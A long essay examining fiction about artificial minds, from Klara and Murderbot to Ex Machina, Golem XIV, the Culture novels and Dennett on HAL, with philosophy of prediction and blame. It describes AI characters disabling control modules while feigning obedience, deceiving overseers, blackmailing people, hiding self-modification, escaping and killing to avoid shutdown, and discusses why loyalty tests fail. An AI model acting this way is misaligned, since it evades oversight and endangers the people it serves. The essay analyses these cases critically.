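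Most of these inferences are reasonable for someone who has seen little except one street. A human child with the same evidence might think the same until an adult explained that the beggar had been asleep. Klara's affection makes the mistake more harmful, because she is willing to make sacrifices for Josie. With the help of Josie's father, who doesn't know what she hopes to gain, she drains some of the fluid from her own head to wreck the machine, at some risk to her abilities. She later discovers that there is another machine. Eventually sunlight floods Josie's bedroom and Josie recovers, so Klara never has reason to give up her theory.

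Klara's values are sound, and she commits the sabotage because she lacks information that someone ought to have given her. Josie's mother hopes that Klara might replace Josie if Josie dies, so she takes a great interest in how well Klara can imitate her, but hardly anyone asks Klara what she thinks the sun is. Asking might not have been enough, because Klara fears that explaining her plan will spoil it. But the people who made and sold her knew that she would learn by watching, and they could have told her more about what she was looking at. By the end of the novel, Josie has grown up and left for college, and nobody seems to feel that they owe Klara anything further. Klara is alone in a scrapyard, going over her memories without complaint.

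### A security unit with nothing to stop it

The narrator of Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017) is a security unit built from machinery and cloned human tissue. A company rents it out to protect people on dangerous planets and controls it with a governor module, which punishes disobedience. The unit, which privately calls itself Murderbot, has secretly hacked the module and can do as it likes. It could have used this freedom to kill people, but it began watching the company's entertainment channels instead. Some 35,000 hours later, it still pretends to be under control, does its job without much enthusiasm and watches serials whenever it can.

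Removing a restraint such as Murderbot's module lets a mind act on its own wishes but does not determine what those wishes are, so a massacre need not follow. Radius, in *R.U.R.*, wanted to be master over people, while Murderbot mostly wants them to stop looking at it. Murderbot is guarding a group of scientists when their enemies fit it with a device that will soon force it to attack them. It warns the scientists and then shoots itself to prevent the attack.

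Murderbot's past gives people some reason to fear it. One of the scientists discovers that it once killed 57 people. Murderbot explains that a cheap governor module malfunctioned and made it lose control, and that it hacked the replacement so that this could not happen again. It is not completely certain of this account. Even if it is right, one case of a unit killing while restrained and one of a unit behaving peacefully while free do not show that free units are generally safe. They do suggest that a maker who relies on a device for control should worry about faults in the device and who else might use it, and should also consider what the unit would do without it.

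Mensah, the scientists' leader, treats Murderbot better than the company does. She buys it and plans to take it to her home planet, where it could live freely under the care of a guardian. The offer is kind and resembles what Ana wants for Jax. But Murderbot has spent its life doing what its owners chose, and Mensah made this plan without asking what it wanted. It slips away on a cargo ship, leaving her a message that it doesn't know what it wants, but doesn't want anyone else to decide for it.

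## Minds that people cannot read

Readers know what Klara and Murderbot think because both narrate their own stories. The people around them have to guess, and in most fiction about artificial minds the reader does too. A being's behaviour may look the same whatever thoughts, if any, produce it. Or the being may be so much more intelligent than people that they could not follow its thoughts even if it shared them.

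Philosophers call the first difficulty the problem of other minds. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so how can anyone know what it feels, or whether it feels anything? John Stuart Mill answered in 1865 with an analogy. A man knows that burns hurt him and make him cry out, so when a neighbour with a similar body cries out after a burn, he infers that the neighbour is in pain too. Critics reply that the man is generalising from his own case alone.

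The inference is even less reliable for an artificial mind, which may work nothing like a person's. Its maker may also have designed it to cry out, which would explain the cry whether or not it felt pain. Turing thought people should give a machine that converses well the benefit of the doubt, as they politely do with one another.

### Olimpia's silence

In E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), a student named Nathanael takes a doll for a living woman despite signs that she is not one. The doll, Olimpia, is supposedly the daughter of his physics professor, and she sits motionless for hours at the window opposite his. Her eyes look blank until he sees her through a pocket telescope bought from a travelling dealer, which makes them seem to come alive. At a party she sings and dances in perfectly strict time, and her hand is ice cold until he has held it for a while.

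Nathanael spends whole days reading Olimpia his poems. She never knits, yawns or plays with a lapdog while he reads, and she answers only "Ah, ah!", which he takes as a sign of a profound soul. His friend Siegmund warns him that everyone else finds her stiff and soulless. Nathanael replies that only a poetic nature can recognise another. Then he finds the professor and the dealer fighting over her body, sees that her face has no eyes, and goes mad.

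The professor lies about what Olimpia is, but Nathanael imagines her feelings himself, which is easy because she is silent and never contradicts him. When his fiancée, Clara, tells him to throw a gloomy poem into the fire, he calls her a lifeless automaton. He apparently judges whether someone has a mind by how fully they agree with him, so the doll seems to him to have more of a mind than Clara does.

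After the scandal, suspicious lovers in the town ask their sweethearts to sing a little out of time and to say things that show some thought. The scene is funny and the test is reasonable, but the test would stop working if somebody built a doll that sings out of time.

### A test that humans might fail

The androids in Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) can answer questions as a human would, so the police look for reactions that are hard to control. Rick Deckard hunts androids who have escaped to Earth, where he can legally kill them. To test a suspect, he attaches a sensor to the cheek, shines a light into one eye, and describes situations that mostly involve harm to animals. A human should blush and tense the eye muscles at once. Androids are thought to lack empathy, so they should react weakly or too late.

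Deckard's superior warns him that some psychiatrists think a small group of human patients with unusually flat emotions would also fail the test. The police would discover the mistake only after killing them. Even a low error rate could lead to many deaths if the police tested widely. If the test wrongly failed one human in a thousand (an invented figure), testing a city of 100,000 people would condemn about 100 humans to catch the six androids Deckard is after.

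The company that makes the androids exploits this worry. Deckard tests Rachael Rosen, the supposed niece of its head, and decides that she is an android. Her uncle says that she is human and that growing up on a spaceship explains her odd reactions. Deckard almost believes him. Then Deckard mentions that his briefcase is made of human baby skin, and the needles on his instrument jump a moment too late, which shows that Rachael is an android.

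The test does measure something. Later in the novel, an android called Pris calmly snips the legs off a spider to see whether it can walk on four, to the horror of the man sheltering her. But it measures only one kind of feeling, and the police treat that feeling as the difference between a person and a thing. The android Luba Luft sings Mozart beautifully and is moved by a painting. Phil Resch, the bounty hunter who kills her, seems to enjoy his work, and he passes as human. The questions concern animals, so none would reveal how little he feels for androids. Deckard begins to feel for them himself, which makes his job harder and suggests he was right to call the reaction empathy.

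### Ava and Samantha

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, Caleb, a young programmer, spends a week at the remote house of his employer, Nathan, who wants him to judge whether the android Ava is conscious. Caleb can see her mechanical limbs through the glass between them. During power cuts, when Nathan's cameras are off, Ava tells Caleb not to trust Nathan. She also seems to be falling in love with him. Nathan points out that Ava may like Caleb or may be unable to like anyone, but that she may also be pretending.

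Nathan eventually reveals that the real test was whether Ava could get Caleb, her only means of escape, to help her. This would take imagination, self-awareness and an understanding of other people, so Nathan counts her success as proof of intelligence. He believes he has stopped the escape in time, but Caleb reprogrammed the locks the night before. Ava and another android kill Nathan. She then walks out and leaves Caleb locked inside.

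In *Ex Machina*, Caleb pays close attention to Ava during their sessions, but he cannot learn from them whether she loves him or is using him, because she would behave the same way in either case until the door opened. She leaves him behind when she escapes, which is strong evidence that she didn't care for him. It is much weaker evidence that she feels nothing, since a human prisoner might do the same to a man who had come to test her, and Ava smiles on her way out when nobody is there to see it.

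In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's personal letters for a living, installs an operating system called Samantha on his computer. He falls in love with her voice, and she falls in love with him. One day he asks whether she is talking to anyone else at that moment. She is talking to 8,316 others, and she is in love with 641 of them. She is not using anybody, and she says that loving the others doesn't make her love Theodore any less, but he cannot see how that could be true.

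Samantha had been wondering how to tell Theodore that her love was not exclusive, so she bears some blame. But there is no sign that she ever lied about her feelings. Theodore assumed that her love would be exclusive because human love affairs usually are, and because a human lover has limited time. Samantha doesn't have that limit. In the end she and the other operating systems leave for somewhere she cannot describe to him.

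The three men go wrong in different ways. Nathanael projects feelings onto a doll that has none. Ava deceives Caleb, although he also does some projecting, which Nathan encouraged by designing her face to suit Caleb's tastes. Theodore misunderstands Samantha even though she tells him the truth, because the words he knows mean something different when a mind like hers uses them. Better lie detection might have saved Caleb, but it would not have helped Theodore understand Samantha.

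### Pygmalion by request

Nathanael's story belongs to an old tradition that includes Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, in which the sculptor Pygmalion falls in love with his own statue and Venus brings it to life. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compared stories of this kind written by people and by language models, which are computer systems that learn to predict text. In June 2019, 250 American crowdworkers each wrote a story from one of two short prompts. In both prompts, a human creates an artificial human. In one, the creator falls in love with it, and in the other, another person does. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced 80 stories from the same prompts.

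Beguš found the Pygmalion pattern in every response and concluded that it lies deep in the imagination of both people and language models. But the prompts had already supplied the creation and the love, so the pattern's presence in every response is weaker evidence than it sounds. The details the writers added are more informative. The prompts did not mention the artificial human's sex, but in the crowdworkers' stories it was female about 69 per cent of the time. All 330 stories involved science or technology, and none had a sculptor as the creator.

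Only the human writers wrote about loneliness (25 stories) or replacing someone who had died. The models' stories were very similar to one another, especially those from GPT-3.5. They tended to open with "Once upon a time", introduce a brilliant scientist and end with a lesson, such as that love knows no boundaries. Most treated the romance as a sign of social progress, which leaves little room to question whether the artificial human loves anyone back.

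Some of the crowdworkers did have that doubt. In one story, Lindsey builds Randy, the perfect man, and feels sure that he is grateful to her. She decides that even if he isn't, what matters is that he seems to be. Then Randy meets Elise, a perfect woman whom a man called Tom built for himself, and the two creations fall in love. Lindsey's reasoning works only while Randy has nobody else to choose. In another story, an android named Sarah listens to her owner's memories for seven years. When he dies, she calls the fire department, erases everything he told her and shuts down. A reader could take this for grief or for routine.

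### *Golem XIV*

A mind of superior intelligence would be hard to read even if it were perfectly frank. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem tells the story of such a mind through invented documents that a university press supposedly published in 2047. They include a foreword, instructions for visitors, two lectures by the computer Golem XIV, and an afterword. The literary scholar Palm dates the work's first publication to 1973 and its expanded version to 1981.

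Golem XIV is the last in a series of computers that the Pentagon builds to plan its wars. These machines develop by learning, more like children than ordinary programs, and their builders worry about where the learning will lead. They therefore build in fixed values, such as the national interest and obedience to the President, to act like instincts, on the theory that a man can change his opinions but cannot abolish his urges. A professor warns that a sufficiently advanced computer may question every principle it has been given and get round those it cannot openly oppose. Officials ridicule him, and a computer specially built to have irreproachable morals passes all its tests.

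Golem XIV then tells the general staff that it has no interest in American military supremacy, and does not change its position when they threaten to dismantle it. A still more powerful computer, Honest Annie, completes nine months of education and stops answering questions. Another computer tells a congressional committee that geopolitics is nothing compared with ontology, the study of what exists. The writer of the foreword calculates that the United States has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers", so called because they run on light.

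The Pentagon lends Golem to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scholars. Golem can model a visitor's mind and predict what he will say some time later, but no visitor can do the same to Golem. Sometimes it changes the subject or ends a session without explanation. Dials above the moderator's seat show how much power it is using and how much of it is taking part, but according to the visitors' instructions, neither reading shows how much thought goes into an answer. Golem openly imitates emotions so that people will understand it better.

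Golem is less open with its builders. A retired general complains that it turned itself from their machine into its own master without telling anyone. Golem defends itself before Congress by saying that "Daedalus too declined to inform Minos of certain properties of feather and wax."

Golem and Annie both fall silent for good. In the afterword, Richard Popp, who worked with Golem for years, recalls a group of terrorists who had tried to blow up both computers. Brakes jammed, two men caught meningitis, and an explosion killed four people as they loaded the dynamite. Popp suspects that Annie was responsible, since he thinks it regarded people as a man regards flies. He believes Golem would have stopped the plot so subtly that nobody noticed. But if Golem could act that subtly, nobody could tell whether it interfered in human affairs constantly or never.

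But Popp insists that Golem was "not altogether unpredictable". He could never predict what it would talk about next, but he did not expect it to try to rule people by force. Golem considered violence senseless, much as a mathematician would see no sense in using force on a triangle.

### Vinge's difficulty

Lem had to write lectures for a mind far more intelligent than his own. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had the same problem early in his career, when he wanted to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry in an online reference work, quotes his account. John W. Campbell, Asimov's editor, rejected the attempt with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To know what such a character would think, an author would have to be able to think it too.

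*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes science fiction writers as facing "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge concluded that writers should keep their superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He also distinguished superhuman minds that are like human minds but faster from those that are better in kind. More speed would not produce the second type, just as a thousand years of a dog's thinking might not add up to one human insight.

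An author can fake speed fairly easily by spending months on a puzzle that a character solves in seconds. Arbital lists other tricks from a writing guide by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The author can plant the solution several chapters early, include only puzzles the character can solve, or let a plan work just because it sounds good. These tricks can make a character somewhat cleverer than the author. They are more than enough for Ava, since a screenwriter with enough time can devise her escape.

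Spike Jonze's *Her* does not show Samantha's later life; she leaves the story instead. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, the writer of the foreword explains that most of what Golem said would be incomprehensible to anyone living, so the book prints only a part that people can follow. Even that part largely expresses Lem's own views, so readers learn very little from it about how a superhuman mind would think. In a comment on Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page, Lem says that he shares many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of man, though Golem puts them more emphatically. He does not share its opinion that human emotion is redundant.

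### Predicting the result and none of the moves

Yudkowsky thinks people can still know something about a mind more intelligent than their own. In *Belief in Intelligence*, from Read the Sequences, he says he cannot guess which move Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will make next, but he can predict that Kasparov will win.

A novice playing a master may be 99 per cent sure that he will lose, yet be unable to predict the master's moves. Suppose he can narrow each move down to five that look equally likely. His chance of naming the next move is one in five, and his chance of naming forty in a row is one in 5⁴⁰, or about one in 9 × 10²⁷. If he could name them reliably, he could play those moves himself and would not be a novice.

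The novice's confidence that he will lose cannot come from his forecasts of the master's moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows this by replacing the strong player with one that picks moves at random, using the probabilities the weaker player had assigned to them. The novice would still give each candidate move a one in five chance, but he would now have a reasonable hope of winning. He should also interpret surprises differently. If the master gives away his queen, which the novice thought very unlikely, the novice should expect to lose sooner, because the master has probably seen something he has not. The same move by the random player would improve the novice's chances, and he should take the queen.

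The novice knows only that the master wants to win and is good at it. This is enough to predict the result, except in games so simple that they hold no surprises, such as noughts and crosses, where an adult who has worked out the game can follow everything a genius does.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, as long as his friend can plan a route, knows the city and wants him to catch the flight. The last condition matters most for trust, because a friend who secretly wanted him to miss the flight could use knowledge of the city to make sure he did.

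When people cannot follow a mind's reasoning, they can trust it only if they know what it wants. In chess they usually know, because the rules make winning the goal. But a master playing his small daughter may want her to win. A novice who expects the stronger player to win would then be wrong, even though the master is as skilled as ever.

### The Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels show what life might be like if superior minds wanted people to do well. The Culture is a civilisation that spans much of the galaxy, and Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* traces it to a loose federation that seven or eight humanoid species formed about nine thousand years earlier. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the artificial intelligences called Minds, which govern the places where the Culture's citizens live, many of them vast rings that orbit stars. Nobody has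 to work or go without anything. Like Yudkowsky on the way to the airport, the citizens can predict the outcome without knowing each step, since they could not follow a Mind's calculations but can expect to be comfortable tomorrow.

People in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels cannot expect the truth from artificial minds. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, and he ends up agreeing to travel to a cruel empire that chooses its rulers through a game. His success there helps bring down the empire, as the Culture's planners intended. On the last page, the reader learns that the drone who kept him company on the journey was the one who had blackmailed him. In *Excession* (1996), several Minds conspire to start a war against a species whose cruelty disgusts them, and they deceive other Minds as well as people. Banks's Minds are kind on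 the whole, but people who know this still cannot tell what the Minds will do to them for a good cause.

The essay *the culture novels as a dystopia* also casts doubt on the Minds' kindness. Banks sometimes suggests that the Minds are too intelligent to be anything but good, but the essay objects that the novels contain plenty of superintelligences outside the Culture that do not share its values. This objection seems right, and it fits the chess example, in which knowing a player's skill is separate from knowing its purpose.

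The essay also argues that the Minds must be quietly restricting people's freedom, since any citizen could raise an army of clones with the same ambition, yet nobody has overrun the Culture. The argument has some force, because one such family would be enough to overrun it if the descendants kept multiplying for thousands of years. But the family's neighbours might have stopped it without help from the Minds, or Banks may not have thought of the possibility.

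### How could the characters know?

Asking an artificial mind what it wants works if the mind is honest and the person thinks of the right question. In *Her*, Samantha answers truthfully when Theodore asks whether she is talking to others, but by then she is talking to thousands. In *Ex Machina*, asking would not have helped Caleb, because Ava would have told him that she loved him whether or not it was true.

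Golem's builders relied on having chosen its values themselves, which might have worked if Golem had not later rebuilt itself several times. They also tested its loyalty, but a computer that understands why people are testing it has a reason to pass, whatever it intends to do afterwards.

That leaves the mind's past behaviour, which is useful only if it includes occasions when a well-meaning mind and a hostile one would have acted differently. Caleb had seen no such occasion before he unlocked the door. He had evidence that Ava wanted to leave, since he had seen recordings of earlier androids, one of which battered her own arms to pieces trying to get out. He could have predicted that Ava would escape if he helped her. But he could not tell whether she cared what happened to him, and his safety depended on that.

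The people of the Culture have better evidence that their Minds are benevolent. The Minds could have got rid of them at almost any time in thousands of years, so a hostile Mind would have had little to gain from pretending to be friendly for so long. A being that already has all the power has much less reason to fake goodwill than a prisoner does. But the citizens have this evidence only because earlier generations let the Minds take charge without it. If those generations had been wrong about the Minds, they could not have taken the power back.

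## Predictability, personhood and blame

The people of the Culture rely on their Minds to keep treating them kindly. But many stories suggest that a being whose behaviour people could fully predict would not be a person. In *R.U.R.*, Alquist calls Primus and the second Helena the new Adam and Eve because they disobey him. If he is right that disobedience marks a person, anyone who tries to make one must expect surprises, and someone has to take responsibility for those that hurt people.

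### Dick's androids

Philip K. Dick (1972) put this idea most bluntly in *The Android and The Human*, a speech to a science fiction convention in Vancouver. Dick thought that machines were becoming more like living things and people more like machines. He imagined a man who shoots a robot and is surprised to see it bleed. The dying robot shoots back and sees smoke rise from the electric pump it had thought was the man's heart.

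In Dick's speech, an "android" is usually a human being who has become a means to other people's ends, knowingly or not. "Androidization requires obedience. And, most of all, predictability," Dick says. Authorities who want to use people need them to work as dependably as a flashlight. Dick puts his hope in teenagers because they are not so predictable. He admires the "phone freaks", who build gadgets for making free calls, and a girl who followed a Coca-Cola truck until it parked, filled her car with its crates, and later returned the empty bottles for the deposit.

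Dick also thinks that androids cannot make exceptions. His example is a pigeon trained to inspect parts on an assembly line, which got a grain of corn for each faulty part it rejected. It could work for eighteen hours without tiring, and it went on eagerly after the corn ran out, until people had to remove it from its perch. Dick says that in the pigeon's place he would have cheated when he got hungry, and that a real human mind would occasionally reject a good part just to break the monotony.

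Dick had reason to dislike practices such as doctors giving patients tranquillisers that would spare the authorities any more "sudden surprises". But he treats being predictable and being used as the same thing. A teenager who breaks the law "every chance he gets" is as predictable as one who never breaks it, and the police could easily set a trap for him. Someone rigid can also surprise others. Adam, in *Machines Like Me*, makes no exceptions to honesty, so he fits Dick's description of an android, yet his owners have no idea what he is about to do.

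Dick's own fiction doesn't fit his 1972 speech very well either. The critic Jill Galvan observes that the runaway androids of *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* threaten people as much by their will to independence as by their violence. By the speech's standard, an android who kills its master to get free is less of an android than an obedient citizen. In *Man, Android and Machine* (1975), Dick explained that by "android" he meant a cold thing that passes itself off as human, not a sincere attempt to create a human being in a laboratory. His definition leaves open the possibility that an artificial being could be a person and that a human being might barely qualify as one.

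### Beginnings and promises

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), gives a more careful account of why people are unpredictable. She divides human activity into labour, which keeps people alive; work, which makes lasting things; and action, which takes place directly between people. To act is to begin something that nobody could have expected from what happened before. Because every person is unique, she writes, "the unexpected can be expected from him". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* (2006) explains that by freedom she means this ability to begin something new, not just the ability to choose among existing options. Her favourite example was the American Revolution.

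Arendt's account of action is about human beings. She traces the ability to begin things to birth, and says that only humans can show others who they are. She uses robots as a comparison. If people did things without ever speaking, she says, "performing robots" would take the place of actors, and what they did would be incomprehensible.

Applying Arendt's ideas to an artificial mind therefore goes beyond what she claims. Frankenstein's creature seems to fit them in some ways, since he comes into the world as a stranger, speaks for himself and starts things that nobody planned. But he was made, and Arendt thinks of making as the opposite of acting. A craftsman pictures the finished object and works the material until it matches. Victor chose the creature's features in this way, but then faced somebody who had plans of his own.

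For Arendt, human affairs are uncertain because people cannot guarantee today who they will be tomorrow, and because nobody can foretell what an act will lead to when others can act as well. Her remedy is to make and keep promises, which create "islands of predictability", but she warns that promises lose their power if people try to cover the whole future with them. Sledge tried to cover the whole future with his directive, and the humanoids had never even promised to follow it, because he gave them no choice.

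Her account also suggests that Victor could have asked the creature's companion for her own promise, instead of accepting the creature's promise on her behalf. But he could have asked her only after bringing her to life, so he would have had to take the risk first.

While promises deal with the future, the remedy in *The Human Condition* for deeds already done is forgiveness. Without it, people would be stuck with the consequences for ever, like the sorcerer's apprentice without the formula to break the spell. Arendt adds that revenge is an automatic reaction that others can expect and even calculate, while nobody can predict forgiveness. The creature's revenge in *Frankenstein* is predictable in this way, since he warns Victor that he will be with him on his wedding night and keeps his word. Foreseeing what someone will do is therefore not always a comfort, and in this story an unexpected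 act of forgiveness might have saved several lives.

### A friend alone with £1000

These ideas suggest that makers who want to create persons, as old Rossum does in *R.U.R.*, must accept conduct they cannot foresee, because nobody can fully predict what a person will do.

If the first premise means only that people don't know one another well enough to predict what they will do, it is true, but the same is true of the weather. The premise is specific to persons only if it means that a being whose conduct somebody could fully predict would not be a person, which is much less plausible. Lem's Golem XIV can predict what a visitor will say some time later, yet the visitor is still a person. Predictability depends on who is predicting. Turing's small number program at Manchester was also hard to predict, and that didn't make it a person.

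A more general reply comes from compatibilists, philosophers who think that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (Hobart, 1934) is a classic statement of this view. Hobart imagines leaving you alone in a room with £1000 that belongs to someone else, which you could pocket without anyone finding out. You would have no reason to be offended if he predicted that you would certainly leave it there, but he would rather insult you if he said that you are a free being and that he therefore has no idea what you will do. He points out that calling someone "reliable" or "trustworthy" is making a prediction about them.

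Hobart also explains why people sometimes hate being predictable. "I knew you were going to say that" is annoying because it suggests that the other person has a small and simple mind, not that they lacked a choice. He argues that conduct with no cause would make people less free. If a decision did not come from what a man is and cares about, it might as well have come from a "freakish demon", as if his legs had suddenly carried him somewhere he did not want to go. This is a good answer to Dick, who wanted his pigeon to reject good parts at random, because random pecks would make the pigeon less useful to the factory without giving it any more control over its life.

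An opponent might say that your honesty earns you credit only if you could have taken the money. Hobart agrees that you could have, in the sense that nothing would have stopped you if you had wanted to. This seems enough for an honest friend, but less so for the animal in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, whose breeders made sure it would never want to refuse. Hobart thinks the worth of someone's character is a separate question from its origin, but this leaves open whether anyone should have designed such an animal.

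Even if Hobart's theory of freedom fails, his example shows that one person can foresee another's most important choices without making them any less a person. He knows that you will leave the money alone, but not whether you will spend the time reading or pacing about. Someone can be reliable in character without being predictable in every act, because a good character rules out some acts but leaves many others open.

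This distinction considerably weakens the argument about makers. Its conclusion holds if it means only that people who create a person will not know everything that person will do. It does not follow that they must accept not knowing whether their creation will murder them. A maker could reasonably hope for someone like Hobart's friend, who surprises people at dinner but never steals.

People say "I am sure of him" about someone they have known for years, but a maker has no such record to go on when a new being first opens its eyes. Even reliable behaviour can be harmful when people misunderstand what they are relying on. Adam's owners could have predicted his honesty with complete confidence, but they did not expect it to send Miranda to prison.

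### Could HAL be guilty?

In 1981, a malfunctioning robot arm at the Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, pushed a repairman against a machine that crushed him to death. The repairman had not followed the instructions for shutting down the arm. Dennett opens his essay on HAL with this accident and asks why a newspaper in Philadelphia thought it worth reporting when machines kill workers somewhere every day. He answers that the public thought a robot might have a mind, and so be capable of murder.

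The essay first appeared in 1997 as *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* Murder requires what English and American lawyers call *mens rea*, a guilty mind. According to the definition Dennett quotes, this may be a purpose, a belief or negligence. It does not require feelings, so a cold-blooded killer is as guilty as any other, and Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could be too. The arm at Akashi had no purpose or belief about the repairman, so it was not a murderer. Neither was Bannadonna's bell-striker, if it was only clockwork.

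In 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Garry Kasparov. At one point it took a pawn while Kasparov was attacking its king, a move none of its designers would have dared to play. Dennett says that such play is best explained by attributing beliefs and desires about the game to the computer, and that Deep Blue itself deserves the credit for winning. He thinks the designers deserve congratulations too, but only as Kasparov's teachers do when he wins.

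Dennett gives two reasons why Deep Blue cannot be guilty of anything. It can only play chess and cannot even think of cheating, so it has no opportunity to do wrong. It also lacks what he calls higher-order intentionality, the ability to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so it cannot notice a bad habit in its play and decide to change it. He considers higher-order intentionality necessary for moral responsibility, along with at least a little understanding of what human life is like.

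HAL seems to have both. When it says it cannot rid itself of a suspicion, it is reporting on its own thoughts. It also assures Bowman that it is enthusiastic about the mission, which it has every reason to say whether or not it is true. Dennett comments that being able to mean something brings "the chance that he might not mean it." His point is a better reason than Dick's for expecting surprises from a person. Anyone who can sincerely promise to help can also do so insincerely, and a listener may not be able to tell.

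If HAL can be guilty, it can also have excuses. Dennett considers three, including insanity and brainwashing. HAL may have suffered something like an emotional breakdown, either from a sudden fault or from the strain of the mission, and this would reduce its responsibility as it would a human's. It may also have been brainwashed, since it was trained for its mission. To judge this, Dennett asks whether HAL can still respond to reasons and new evidence. The only sign that it can't is its mistake about the antenna, which may have been an ordinary error.

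The third excuse is duress, which works in the opposite way because it applies to someone who is thinking clearly and has an overwhelming reason to do harm. Bowman and Poole were planning to disconnect HAL. Dennett says that, as HAL's defence lawyer, he would call Bowman's decision to disable it assault rather than murder, since Bowman removes HAL's memory units without smashing them and so leaves it in something like a coma. But HAL may not have known it could wake up again. If so, it may have believed it was fighting for its life, and its trainers may be to blame for not telling it. HAL may also have believed the mission would fail without it. Dennett ends by asking what he would do if he thought the mission mattered more than anything else, and gives no verdict.

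Self-defence is most plausible for HAL's attack on Poole, who had agreed to the plan to disconnect it. It is much weaker for the three men in hibernation, who had threatened nobody and could not have disconnected HAL while asleep. HAL might have feared what they would do when they woke up, but no court would accept that as self-defence. HAL's belief in the mission is not much of a defence either, because many human murderers have believed in a cause.

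### What the makers answer for

Blaming either HAL or its makers does not excuse the other, and Hobart shows why. The earth bears apples by bearing apple trees, he says, so both the earth and the trees bear the apples. In the same way, a man makes his acts even though he did not make his own character. HAL could be guilty of killing the crew while the officials who ordered it to deceive the crew were guilty of something too.

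Hobart has a further reason for not worrying about the past. By the time a man acts, whatever formed him is over and can no longer interfere with what he does. Makers in fiction, unlike heredity, often can still interfere. Blue Gamma can restore a digient from last week's copy, and the company that owns Murderbot controls its units by punishing them. A maker who keeps this kind of control bears more responsibility than one whose involvement ended long ago, because it can still intervene.

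A maker who sets out to create a person can foresee that it will do surprising things, even without knowing which ones, because everyone knows that people do unexpected things. Negligence does not require more foresight than that. A man who lets a strange dog loose in a playground cannot defend himself by saying he didn't know which child it would bite. Makers therefore have a poor excuse if they say they could not have foreseen what happened.

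Parents know that their children will surprise them, but they don't go to prison when a grown son commits a robbery. They are at fault if they neglected him or taught him to steal. It seems fair to judge makers by how much care they took too, but to expect more of them than of parents, because a manufacturer chooses many of a model's traits, can test it before selling it, and makes money from it. Adam's makers took less care than they should have, and Victor took none after the first night.

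Victor's neglect also affects how harshly anyone should treat the creature. Hobart thinks a person with a bad upbringing can still be bad, but that the upbringing is a reason for pity and may show that he is "at root less bad" than he seems. He also thinks punishment is justified only if it works and if society did not unjustly drive the offender to the crime. By this standard, the creature is guilty of murdering Victor's little brother, but Victor has less right than almost anyone to punish him.

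### Two wrongs

David Stork, who introduced Dennett's essay when it was republished in 2020, noticed that *2001* raises questions about murder by a machine and murder of a machine. HAL can be guilty because it has plans, beliefs about itself and some grasp of what will happen to it, and these are also good reasons to think Bowman does something serious when he pulls out its memory. An owner who calls an artificial mind a murderer when it kills cannot consistently treat it as equipment when it objects to being switched off. Susan Calvin comes close to this inconsistency in "Liar!", when she says that Herbie deserved to be driven insane. Herbie could deserve punishment only if he could do wrong, and in that case he would also deserve a hearing.

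It might be possible to wrong an artificial mind that cannot be blamed for what it does. It is wrong to hurt a baby, even though a baby cannot be guilty of anything. Once Dr Gall gives the robots of *R.U.R.* nerves that feel pain, people can wrong them by hurting them, whether or not the robots understand enough to be blamed. The young digients are in a similar position. It is less clear whether a mind could be guilty if it could not be harmed. A mind with purposes but no feelings might meet the legal definition of a murderer, but it is debatable whether switching it off would be bad for it.

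Protecting people from an artificial mind may also mean wronging the mind. Victor tears up the companion because of what she might do, though she has done nothing. Bowman and Poole plan to disconnect HAL after a single mistake, before it has hurt anyone. Their plan is easier to defend, because a crew must be able to trust the computer that keeps it alive and because HAL could be reconnected if they were wrong. In the pod, Bowman wonders what HAL would think about being disconnected, but neither man considers asking it or telling it that the disconnection need not be permanent.

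## What surveys of the stories and their audiences show

The stories discussed so far are mostly famous or unusually good at raising a particular problem, so they may not represent fiction about artificial minds in general. A critic looking for robots that turn on their owners can always find examples. Several groups of researchers have therefore collected larger numbers of works and sorted them by type. Others have studied whether the stories change what readers and viewers think or do.

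### Hopes and fears in pairs

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some fictional and some not. They identified four hopes for AI and matched each with a fear:

- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their identity.
- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant.
- They hope AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that people will stop needing one another.
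- They hope for power over others, and fear that AI will turn against them.

Each hope turns into its matching fear when people lose control of the machines. In "With Folded Hands", Underhill is freed from work but has nothing left to do. In *Colossus*, the government gains power over its enemies but ends up taking orders from a machine.

This scheme sorts stories by what happens to people and records little about why the machine acts. Radius, in *R.U.R.*, and Colossus both belong under the fear of an uprising, but Radius wants power, while Colossus begins by carrying out an order. Cave and Dihal also paired every hope with a fear, so the pairing doesn't show that hopeful stories are as common as frightening ones.

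### Samples chosen by critics and by keyword

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, studied 115 AI characters from works published between 1912 and 2019. Experts supplied the characters, using criteria the researchers had set with help from seven members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan (six critics and one writer). Two experts scored the characters on qualities such as friendliness, consciousness and ability to learn. The researchers then used cluster analysis to group characters with similar scores, and found four types.

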